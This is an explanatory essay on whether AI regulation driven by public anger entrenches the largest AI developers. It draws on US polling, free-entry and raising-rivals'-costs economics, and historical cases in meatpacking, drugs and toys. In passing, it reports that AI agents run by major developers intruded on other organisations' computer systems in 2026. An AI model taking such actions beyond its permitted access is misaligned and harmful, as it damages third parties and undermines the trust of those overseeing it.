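# Does regulation driven by public backlash entrench the largest AI developers?

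## What would it mean for public anger at AI to entrench the largest developers?

Backlash-driven regulation is regulation that legislators pass mainly because the public is angry or afraid, often after a scandal or a visible harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a target of such anger in the United States. Obeying a law costs money, and large companies can usually bear the cost more easily than small ones. Some critics of AI regulation therefore expect that when a public that distrusts the biggest AI companies demands laws against them, the laws will end up shielding those companies from competition.

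R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this argument in an essay on AI safety laws. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in the year before the essay appeared. R Street argues that safety advocates and established AI companies both want regulation, for different reasons, and that the costs of the resulting rules "fall disproportionately on smaller firms or potential entrants".

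An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. Entrenchment is a lasting gain in incumbents' position that would not have occurred without the rule in question. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry gains enough influence over rules or regulators to turn them to its advantage. Capture and entrenchment can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A legislature that no company has lobbied can write a law in good faith that still ruins small firms. An industry can also capture its regulator and obtain a law so weak that it burdens no one, including newcomers.

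### Who leads, and who follows

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. How many exist in late 2026 depends on how near that level a company must be to count. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three real contestants, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from the same week, describes only "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. R Street's essay cites research in which the lead alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

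The ranking of the leading developers also changes quickly. On September 4, 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, placed Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Less than four weeks later Google had a new model level with OpenAI's best on the firm's index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By mid-November OpenAI had moved ahead of Google again with another release and trailed only Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This is real competition, but Google was already an established company, and established companies can trade places even if no new developer can reach the frontier.

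A much larger group of developers follows the leaders. Gul's examples include Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Musk's company in the United States, and dozens of developers in China. Companies are still joining this group. The food-delivery company Meituan, for example, released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of that month. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

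Other measures suggest a larger gap. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the top model's lead over the top open-weight model on its index had grown from 3 points to 12. But the firm had just rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rests on private or held-out tests, and the new tests may account for some of the increase.

### What the public objects to

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. In each poll, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Differences in wording probably account for part of that spread. The 77% came from a Quinnipiac University question about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", while the 55% came from a CBS News and YouGov question about speed without that condition. Four of the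 five polls date from September and October, after AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems.

The complaints are fairly specific. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Some 86% supported independent safety standards for developers even if they slowed progress. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was highly important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

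People with these worries want safety and job security. They may well accept a rule that provides both even if, as the entrenchment claim predicts, it has the side effect of leaving fewer companies in the market.

### The chain of five links

Public anger entrenches the largest developers only if five things happen in order, and different evidence would disprove each one.

1. Anger produces laws. The link fails if legislators hold hearings and pass nothing, or if the law would have passed anyway because experts, advocates or companies wanted it.
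2. The laws impose costs. The link fails if companies already do what the law demands, or if nobody enforces it.
3. The costs weigh more on small firms, in proportion to their size. An exemption for small firms would break this link, provided that it works in practice. So would a duty whose cost rises with a company's sales.
4. Small firms leave the market or never enter it. They may instead pay up, raise their prices, or buy compliance as a service from someone else. Evidence against this link would be a rate of entry and exit no worse than in a similar market without the law. Firms that never started are the hardest part of this to observe, since they leave no record.
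5. The frontier ends up with fewer developers. The link fails if the firms that disappeared had no prospect of training a frontier model, or if others took their place.

Each step sounds plausible, which makes the whole chain sound more probable than it is. Suppose each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all five hold would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. The 70% is invented, and the real values surely differ from step to step and from law to law. But legislatures pass many laws, and a single law for which all five steps held would be enough to entrench the largest developers.

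R Street's essay is strongest on the third link and on motive. Companies that face hard competition have a reason to want rules that hurt their rivals, and they know far more about AI systems than the legislators who must define which developers a law covers. But the essay names no AI company that a rule has driven out, and it describes a lively market in which quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. The essay is reasonable as a warning, though it gives no evidence for the fourth and fifth links.

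### Did anger write the law?

Polling gives less support than one might expect to the idea that public anger leads to AI laws. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share answering yes jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, but it has barely moved since and was 52% again in June 2026. A flat level of concern cannot by itself explain why state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, as reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

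Perhaps the worry has become a demand for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation in October, six points higher than in December 2025. Or legislators may take a few years to catch up with their voters. Much of the drafting may also have little to do with public opinion, and this looks likely for one important group of laws.

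California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of large advanced models to write protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack, and legislators in Illinois built on them in 2026. These scenarios come from specialists, and R Street attributes the push for AI safety bills to a community of safety advocates. It says such groups shape how lawmakers understand a new technology. The anger that followed the agent intrusions of 2026 also cannot have caused laws passed in 2025. Public backlash more plausibly explains rules on how chatbots may talk to children, or local votes against data centers.

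Public anger may still have helped the expert-written laws pass. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, and legislators rarely agree so widely on something their voters dislike. To judge how much backlash contributed to each law, we need to know who drafted it, what event preceded it, and whether it would have passed if the public had been less angry. If a law written by specialists turns out to favour the leading developers, that is evidence about regulation in general, but little evidence about backlash.

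Public anger does not always produce the law people demand. ABC News reports that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad AI bills they considered too onerous for the industry, and legislators came back with narrower ones.

### Three markets

Much of the disagreement about entrenchment comes from treating AI as a single market, when there are at least three. The first is for frontier models, where two to six companies compete. The second is for somewhat less capable models, which come from dozens of developers, many of whom give the weights away. The third is for products built on models, such as homework tutors, customer-service agents and tools for sorting job applications. The makers of these products often rent a model from a developer or download an open-weight one instead of training their own.

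A rule can concentrate one of these markets without changing another. Suppose a law required every company offering a chatbot to the public to pay for a yearly outside audit costing $500,000. A tutoring start-up with $2 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of its revenue on the audit, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.001%. Some of the start-ups would close, making the market for chatbot products more concentrated. The number of companies training frontier models would stay the same, because the tutoring start-ups weren't going to train one. A developer that publishes open weights and runs no chatbot would not have to pay for an audit, though it might lose some users.

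The largest developers could still gain from the audit law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell chatbots and would probably pick up some of the customers that the start-ups left behind. That would entrench them in the product market. It might also entrench them at the frontier if the extra revenue paid for more training, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Now suppose that the law applied only to models trained with a very large amount of computation. The tutoring start-up would be exempt. The company at risk would be a challenger about to cross the threshold, which would take on a frontier developer's duties before it had a frontier developer's income. The closing of small app makers therefore doesn't prove that regulation concentrates the frontier, because they compete in a different market. Someone who cited an exemption for start-ups as proof of the opposite would make the same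 mistake, since the exemption does nothing for that challenger.

### The comparison with a world without the rule

Entrenchment is defined by comparing the market under a rule with the same market, at the same time, without it. The fact that three companies lead frontier AI while AI laws exist therefore doesn't show that the laws entrenched anyone.

Counting companies before and after a law can overstate or understate how much the law entrenched the largest developers. If six companies train frontier models when a law passes and only three do so five years later, the law may appear responsible. But if rising training costs would have removed the same three companies anyway, the law did not entrench the remaining three. If six companies still remain after five years but nine would have been competing without the law, the law kept three out even though concentration did not visibly rise.

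Some of the public dispute over AI laws is about what would happen without them. R Street expects rules to help the leading companies. When President Trump moved in December 2025 to restrain state AI laws, critics in both parties feared that a ban on state regulation would favor the AI giants. Both could be right, because a company may earn more with no rule at all and still lose less from a rule than its smaller rivals do. Only a lasting gain in market position, not higher profit alone, counts as entrenchment.

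Nobody can observe what would have happened without a law, so researchers compare the outcome with something similar: a neighbouring state that passed no such law, firms just below the size at which a duty begins, or the trend in the same market before the law. These comparisons are feasible in the product market, which has many small firms, but much harder at the frontier. There are too few frontier companies for statistical analysis, and because they sell almost everywhere, a law in one large state can change what they do in all the others. Companies may also adjust before a law takes effect, which distorts the comparison with earlier years.

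## How can a safety rule help the firms it regulates?

A company can benefit from a costly rule it must obey if the rule hurts its competitors more. Whether this happens depends largely on how the cost varies with company size. A fixed compliance cost is the same for firms of any size. Writing a safety protocol is an example, because it takes about as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. A variable compliance cost rises with sales, as when a company has to check the age of every new user.

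A duty that costs every firm $1 million a year takes 10% of a firm's revenue if that revenue is $10 million and 0.01% if it is $10 billion. The smaller firm may still have a large enough profit margin to stay open. The fixed cost also gives it no reason to raise its prices, because it owes the same $1 million however much it sells. The cost changes the market only when it stops a business from being worth running.

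### How many firms a market can hold

Economists study this with free-entry models, in which firms keep entering a market as long as one more could cover its fixed cost. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, sets out a standard version, based on the work of the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price depends on the total sold.

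Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity firms sell, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit sold. Each unit costs c to make, and each firm pays a fixed cost F to be in the market.

1. A firm that sells q units while its rivals sell R units in total earns (a − b(q + R) − c)q before its fixed cost.
2. Its earnings are highest when a − c − bR − 2bq = 0.
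3. With n identical firms, R = (n − 1)q, so each firm sells q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)).
4. The price then exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying this by q, each firm earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before its fixed cost.
5. Entry stops when one more firm would earn less than F. Setting earnings equal to F gives n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1, which we round down to a whole number.

The table takes a − c = 100 and b = 1.

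| Fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | Price minus unit cost | Profit per firm after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 500 | 3 | 25 | 125 |
| 505 | 3 | 25 | 120 |
| 630 | 2 | 33 | 481 |

Raising the fixed cost from 100 to 400 cuts the market from nine firms to four and doubles the gap between price and unit cost. Raising it from 500 to 505 leaves all three firms in business and lowers each one's profit by 5.

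The effect of a compliance cost therefore depends on its size relative to firms' other fixed costs. For chatbot start-ups with other fixed costs of $1 million each, the $500,000 yearly audit would raise F by half, and a market with room for nine of them would have room for only seven. For developers that each spend $5 billion before their first sale, the same audit would raise F by 0.01%, and the number of developers would change only if one of them was already about to leave. Paperwork is thus a poor explanation for why so few firms develop frontier models, though a rule that delayed a new model for months could cost a developer far more.

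The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the straight-line demand curve. *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium* (Corchón and Fradera) proves that, for a broad class of such markets, a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or the total amount they sell.

Market growth can offset the cost of a safety rule. Polo shows that if unit costs are constant, the number of firms depends on the fixed cost divided by the size of the market. If the number of customers quadruples, the fixed cost can also quadruple without reducing the number of firms.

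But growth doesn't make room for more firms in every industry. Where companies compete by outspending one another on research or advertising, a larger market makes winning more valuable, so they spend more. In one of Polo's examples, each firm's market share is proportional to its advertising budget raised to a power γ. If γ is 1.5, the number of firms approaches γ/(γ − 1), or three, however large the market becomes. The fixed cost of entry doesn't affect this limit, so an industry like this would stay concentrated with or without a compliance rule.

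### Gaining from a cost that everyone pays

The firms in the table earn no profit after fixed costs, whether there are nine of them or four. The market has become more concentrated, but the remaining firms are no more profitable. When fixed costs rise by the same amount for every firm, an incumbent gains only if a rival leaves and the market can't support a replacement.

The last row of the table shows an example. Three firms each earn 625 before fixed costs. A rule raises the fixed cost from 500 to 630, which 625 doesn't cover, so one firm leaves. The remaining two then earn 1,111 each before fixed costs. Each firm's profit rises from 125 to 481, even though it pays 130 more in fixed costs.

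*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that, in a wide range of models, an incumbent can profit from higher fixed costs that drive out rivals, because each departure helps the survivors more than the one before. Going from nine firms to eight adds about 23 to each survivor's earnings, while going from three to two adds 486. The incumbent can profit even if its own fixed costs rise somewhat more than its rivals' do.

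However, the incumbent has to be confident that it will be among the survivors. If the firms are identical, nothing determines which one leaves. Hviid and Olczak address this by assuming that when a firm raises everyone's costs, its rivals infer that it means to stay. That seems reasonable for a company with years of funding, but less so for an incumbent already struggling.

An equal rise in all firms' variable costs usually reduces their profits. If a rule added 10 to every firm's unit cost while the fixed cost stayed at 500, all three firms would survive, but each one's profit would fall from 125 to about 6.

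An incumbent can also gain without driving anyone out, if the rule adds enough to its rivals' costs. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 paper of that name by Salop and Scheffman. The paper models a market with one dominant firm and many small ones, each too small to affect the price. A rule that makes every sale more expensive for the small firms leads them to sell less, which pushes up the price. The dominant firm profits if, at the quantity it was already selling, the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

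Suppose a rule adds $4 per customer to the small firms' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. The price rises by only $3, because some customers give up the product as it gets more expensive. The dominant firm now makes $2 more per customer. If customers had been more willing to give up the product and the price had risen by only 50 cents, the dominant firm would make 50 cents less per customer. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, conclude that the price is more likely to rise by more than the dominant firm's costs when the rule costs that firm little, when it cuts the small firms' supply sharply, and when customers keep buying at higher prices.

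A rule can favour some companies even if it treats them all the same on paper. Salop and Scheffman cite an American antitrust case about coal mining. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the industry-wide wage agreement in that case had favoured the largest producers. Every mine paid the same wages, but small mines relied more on labour and large ones more on machinery, so wages made up a larger share of the small mines' costs.

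Salop and Scheffman were writing about raising rivals' costs as a deliberate strategy, which they compared with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs is safer for the large firm because it requires no period of losses and can be profitable even if every rival stays in business. The effect on profits is the same whatever the motive, so an angry legislature could help the large firm by accident.

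### Why an industry might ask for regulation

A company has a reason to want a costly rule if the rule can raise its profits. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further and argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists now identify the article with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

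Stigler argued that a powerful industry would rather have the state keep newcomers out than receive a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share of it. This was his explanation for policies like the American limits on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices when the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 15,900 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight.

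The truck weight limits he studied are closer to a safety rule, because heavy trucks damage roads. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where railways carried freight over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, so legislators may have wanted both to protect the railways and to limit road damage.

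Some of Stigler's evidence is weak. He predicted that larger and more urban occupations would obtain licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. He also accepted that some regulation clearly hurts the regulated industry, citing heavy taxes on whiskey. He accepted too that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

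Stigler's theory fits public backlash awkwardly. He thought industries got their way mainly because voters pay little attention to rules that cost each of them little. He expected democratic politics to carry out "all strongly felt preferences of majorities", and most Americans feel strongly about AI safety. An industry facing an angry public should therefore have less influence over its regulation than airlines or oil refiners had. It may keep more of that influence over details few voters follow, such as who must file an audit and what the audit must contain.

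We can learn little about a company's motives from its support for a rule. Hviid and Olczak warn officials that a firm arguing for a rule that raises its own costs may expect the rule to drive out some competitors. But a company that feared an accident would support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes coalitions in which moral campaigners and profit-seekers support the same rule.

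### When the advantage shrinks or reverses

Legislators can exempt firms below a certain size from a safety rule. The largest firms then pay a cost that their smaller rivals avoid, and by Salop and Scheffman's condition the largest firms should normally lose from the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this approach for India, whose data protection law allows the government to reserve the heaviest duties for the largest data processors. It adds that this works only if the government uses the power for that purpose.

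Exemptions can leave medium-sized firms worst off. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work. The share is about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that it is also 18% higher than at large firms. The researchers suggest that exemptions and lighter enforcement may protect the smallest companies, while the largest spread their fixed costs over more business. If AI rules follow the same pattern, the burden will be heaviest, relative to size, for companies that are too large for an exemption but still smaller than the leaders. However, the estimates cover American regulation as a whole, and they count only wages, so they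 miss what a small firm pays an outside lawyer.

A duty whose cost grows in proportion to sales also removes the advantage of size. If a company must pay 10 cents to check each new user's age, the cost per user is the same for a start-up as for a large firm. Such a duty can still reduce the number of firms. In the free-entry formula, a higher unit cost c lowers n because each firm has less left to cover its fixed cost. In the example with three firms, adding 10 to the unit cost left all of them in business, but adding 11 would force one out.

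Liability for harm can favour small firms because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Suppose two companies each run a 1% risk of causing $100 million in damage. A company with billions in assets faces an expected loss of $1 million. A start-up with $5 million would go bankrupt before paying in full, so its expected loss is $50,000. The start-up bears a twentieth of the cost for the same risk and so has less reason to be careful.

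Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue that liability tied to outcomes gives AI vendors a reason to prevent harm even when outsiders cannot easily inspect their systems. Their model sets no limit on what a vendor can pay, but for a start-up that limit may matter most, because it caps what the firm can lose. The small firm's advantage would shrink if the law required every developer to carry insurance. Lawsuits also have fixed costs, since a start-up must pay lawyers even to defeat a bad claim.

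Finally, customers who would otherwise stay with a famous brand may trust an unknown one enough to try it if both have passed the same required test. In the free-entry model, newcomers would then gain customers, which could make up for the cost of the test.

Chile's government, for example, began to require evidence that generic drugs were bioequivalent, meaning that they act in the body much as the original drug does. Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre (2022), in *Quality Regulation and Competition*, find that the rule reduced the number of drugs on the market by 21% and raised the average price people paid by 13%. But it also made patients more willing to buy unbranded generics, and high-quality drugs replaced low-quality ones. Atal and colleagues estimate that consumers were better off overall, despite higher prices and fewer firms.

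So the rule in Chile helped good entrants but left the market more concentrated. Corchón and Fradera show that a rise in demand can reduce the number of firms if customers also become more sensitive to price. A certificate could well make customers more price-sensitive, since buyers who believe all certified products are equally safe have less reason to pay extra for any one of them.

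## Did earlier safety scandals leave industries in fewer hands?

Congress regulated meat in 1906, drugs in 1962 and toys in 2008 after scandals that frightened the public. It regulated tobacco in 2009 after decades of evidence about smoking. Critics of regulation often say these laws were meant to restrain big companies but helped them instead. They are partly right in each case, but the evidence that the rules caused lasting concentration is weaker than they suggest, particularly for meat.

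### The Jungle and the meat packers

Upton Sinclair, a socialist novelist, published *The Jungle* in February 1906 to expose the lives of workers in Chicago's slaughterhouses. His readers cared more about the diseased meat. Meat sales fell, and in June Roosevelt (1906) urged Congress in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* to pass Senator Albert Beveridge's inspection bill. The Meat Inspection Act became law on June 30. It required federal inspectors to examine the carcass of every animal slaughtered for sale across state lines or abroad, and it allowed the Department of Agriculture to set sanitary standards for the plants.

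The historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism*, argues that the large packers wanted the 1906 meat inspection law. European governments had banned American meat in the 1880s, and Congress created federal inspection in 1891 to win those markets back. By 1904 inspectors covered 73% of the animals that the largest packers killed but few of those killed by small packers, who therefore avoided losses from sick cattle that an inspector would have condemned. At the 1906 hearings the packers' representative asked Congress to extend inspection. He objected to paying for it and to printing dates on cans, and the packers won on both points.

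Newman (2024), an economist at the free-market Mises Institute, revises this account in *Playing the Defense*. Newman finds that the packers didn't start the campaign for the 1906 law and had good reason to fear it, since Beveridge's bill would have made them pay for inspection. They spent June getting the bill changed. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap 1991) traces the 1891 law partly to the packers' opponents: local slaughterhouses that were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef, and farmers who sold cattle to the Chicago firms. The two accounts are compatible, since small competitors helped spread the fear of diseased meat and the large packers later used that fear to get government certification at taxpayers' expense.

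Meatpacking was already concentrated. By 1888 four companies produced two-thirds of the country's dressed beef, largely because of refrigerated railcars and their own chains of cold warehouses. Federal investigators put the largest packers' share of national slaughter at about 45% in 1905.

The fate of small packers after 1906 is harder to establish. Newman reports that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. But Farrington, in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, a government circular based on a 1908 talk, reports that the number of plants under federal inspection rose from 163 to 708 in the law's first year. Plants generally needed inspection to sell across state lines, so a fall to 300 would mean that hundreds of plants left interstate trade within three years, or that the 300 were companies owning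 several plants each. Newman's sources include a trade journal's report of testimony by packers, one of whom blamed the law for high meat prices. Kolko reports that the number of companies grew by 52% between 1899 and 1909, but most of that period came before the law, so the number could still have fallen after it passed.

Some small packers probably closed. Newman describes plants that had to rebuild or buy separate machinery for pure and mixed lard. He also cites complaints that the Department of Agriculture refused to send inspectors to firms too small to justify the expense, so those firms had to stop selling across state lines. In terms of free-entry models, the law raised fixed costs, while the government paid for inspection, a cost that would otherwise have grown with output.

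Newman also cites the rise in profits at Armour, one of the largest packers, from 6% of the company's net worth in 1906 to over 9% in 1910. This is weak evidence, because *The Jungle* cut meat sales in 1906.

The largest packers' share of cattle slaughter rose from 36% in 1909 to 55% in 1918, but the First World War had greatly increased demand for their exports. Their share then fell for decades, to 22% in 1967, while the 1906 inspection act remained in force. Refrigerated trucks let new packers open near the farms, and supermarket chains bought from them directly. Federal beef grading also helped new packers, because buyers could trust the grade without knowing the packer. The act is therefore a fairly good example of scandal-driven regulation that did not permanently consolidate an industry, though it may have helped the largest packers for a time.

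The law's effect on safety is clearest where it didn't apply. Farrington estimates that in 1907 local butchers killed about 5 million cattle and 10 million hogs without federal inspection. When Indiana's board of health visited 327 such slaughterhouses, only 23 met its sanitary standards. A butcher at one uninspected plant said people brought animals there because federal inspectors would have condemned the sick ones. Farrington worked for the inspection bureau and was arguing for more inspection, but the Indiana figures are hard to dismiss. The exemption for local trade kept small slaughterhouses open but left their customers at risk from unsafe meat.

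### Two later meat laws

By the 1960s, federal inspection still did not cover 15% of slaughtered animals and 25% of processed meat, according to Time's *Meat Fit to Eat*. The Wholesome Meat Act of 1967 required states to bring their own inspection up to the federal standard. In its leaflet *How It's Geared to Small Meat Plants*, USDA assured small operators that the law was not meant to impose strict building standards that might put them out of business. The federal government also offered to pay up to half of each state's inspection costs, according to *Implications of the 1967 Federal Meat Inspection Act*.

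Kennedy (2016), in *Slaughterhouse Shortage in the U.S*, an article for a group that campaigns for small farms, counts nearly 10,000 slaughterhouses in 1967 and 2,770 in 2015. But the timing of the industry's concentration doesn't fit the Wholesome Meat Act well. The four largest packers had 22% of cattle slaughter in both 1967 and 1977. Their share rose to 59% by 1990, after Iowa Beef Processors had shown that it was much cheaper to cut up carcasses at the plant and ship the meat in boxes. Demand for beef was also falling, and the leading firms bought up competitors. Hopkins, in *The Wholesome meat act and the Tennessee livestock-meat industry*, found that the act had not impeded firms from entering or leaving the business in that state, though the number of slaughter plants may have fallen slightly.

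The next major rule followed several outbreaks of food poisoning, including one at Jack in the Box restaurants in 1992 and 1993 that killed four children. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required every meat and poultry plant to test for bacteria and to write a plan identifying where contamination could occur and how the plant would control it. The largest plants had until January 1998 to put their plans into effect, and those with fewer than 10 employees or under $2.5 million in sales had until January 2000.

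*Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002) counted federally inspected plants before and during the regulations' implementation.

| Plant size | Plants in 1993 | Plants in 1996 | Plants in early 2000 | Share leaving, 1993–96 | Share leaving, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 639 | 609 | 567 | 12.5% | 19.9% |
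| Small | 274 | 247 | 221 | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Large | 59 | 64 | 63 | 3.4% | 1.6% |

The jump in exits among very small plants is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks. The second period was longer. If the first lasted three years and the second nearly four, the yearly exit rate rose only from about 4% to a little over 5%. Some plants that appear to have closed may have switched to state inspection. New very small plants also opened at a higher rate in the second period, 13.0% against 7.8%, which Muth and colleagues attribute to a strong economy. Small plants often fail anyway. Pork Business' *Meat Processing Plants* describes a study of 7,839 plants in which 62% failed between 1997 and 2020, with small and medium plants more likely to fail than large ones.

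A follow-up study, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007), handles the timing better. It found that smaller meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was taking effect than before it, but less likely afterwards. This may be because the rule brought forward closures that would have happened within a few years anyway. The rule had little effect on small poultry plants while it was being phased in, though it may have caused closures later.

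Researchers disagree about how much the rule favoured large plants. Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, surveyed smaller processors and found that the very smallest had higher compliance costs even after allowing for scale. Ollinger (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, found that sanitation and process control took about the same share of costs at large and small plants. But he measured tasks that plants already performed before 1996, and the new rule also required a written plan, which is closer to a fixed cost.

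Interviews by Muth and colleagues suggest why the gap may have been smaller than expected. Large plants bought steam equipment to kill bacteria and hired up to 20 more quality-control staff. The smallest typically gave an existing employee, often the owner, about an hour of extra work a day. Many smaller plants also stopped making seasonal or ethnic specialties because each would have needed its own plan, a loss that doesn't show up in counts of surviving plants.

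Ollinger estimates that the rule raised production costs by about 1.1%, more than seven times the government's original estimate. Health care savings would still be more than twice the cost, assuming the rule cut food poisoning by 20%. The four largest packers already slaughtered 82% of steers and heifers in 1994, two years before the rule, and the very small plants that closed were not going to become rivals to them.

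### Thalidomide and new drugs

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it. After newspapers reported her refusal in July 1962, Congress amended the drug law within three months. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required them to prove that it worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Previously, they could go ahead if the agency didn't object in time.

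The bill had begun as an attempt to increase competition. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating high drug prices and wanted to make companies license their patents to rivals. The industry defeated that part of the bill. The scandal then led Congress to pass a version that made it more expensive to bring a drug to market.

The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier pattern to predict what would have happened without the amendments, and attributed the fall to them. He estimated that patients lost more from the absence of useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

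American regulation may not have caused the fall in new drugs, which began before 1962 and also happened in other countries. Lacy Glenn Thomas, in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), therefore compared American companies with British ones, which faced looser rules. Thomas found that FDA regulation badly damaged the research productivity of smaller American firms. Large firms lost much less, and they gained enough sales from weaker competition to make up for it. This is close to what Hviid and Olczak's model predicts for firms that survive a rise in fixed costs.

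Thomas's study is the best evidence from the four industries that a safety rule helped large firms at the expense of small ones. Even so, the four largest drug makers had about a quarter of the industry's sales both before the amendments and in the two decades after. It seems that the rule changed which companies could afford to invent drugs but did not leave the whole market to a few of them.

The safety gain was real, though thalidomide is a poor example of it because Kelsey had already stopped the drug under the old law. A better example is the FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, which found no good evidence that about 1,050 of roughly 3,400 products worked.

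A later change shows how much the rule's design mattered. After 1962, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a new drug usually had to repeat the original maker's clinical trials, even after the patent expired. In 1984, Congress let such companies rely on the original trials if they showed that their copy acted the same way in the body. Patients still got tested drugs, and generics rose from about 19% of American prescriptions to about 90%.

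### Lead paint and toy makers

In 2007 Mattel recalled about 2 million toys because their paint contained too much lead. Other companies had similar recalls, mostly of toys made in China. The toy industry's main trade association, whose members included Mattel and its large rival Hasbro, called for mandatory testing. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008 with almost no opposition. It lowered the limits on lead and required manufacturers to have an independent laboratory test their children's products.

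Having to test each design is especially hard on a workshop that makes many designs in small numbers. Suppose testing one toy design costs $1,000. A company that sells a million copies pays a tenth of a cent per toy, while a woodworker who sells 100 pays $10 per toy. A woodworker with 20 designs would pay $20,000 before the first sale.

The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if regulators were satisfied that management couldn't influence the results. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped cause the law, so the company could do much of its testing in-house. There is a reasonable case for the arrangement, since a large company can afford a well-equipped laboratory and regulators could withdraw their approval. But small makers had no practical way to use it and had to pay outside laboratories.

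Craft toy makers organised against the law, and Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States and blamed the cost of testing. The Commission repeatedly postponed enforcement of some testing rules. In 2011 Congress let companies with no more than $1 million in revenue from consumer products skip some outside tests for any product they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year. These companies still needed outside tests for hazards such as lead paint and small parts that a child could choke on.

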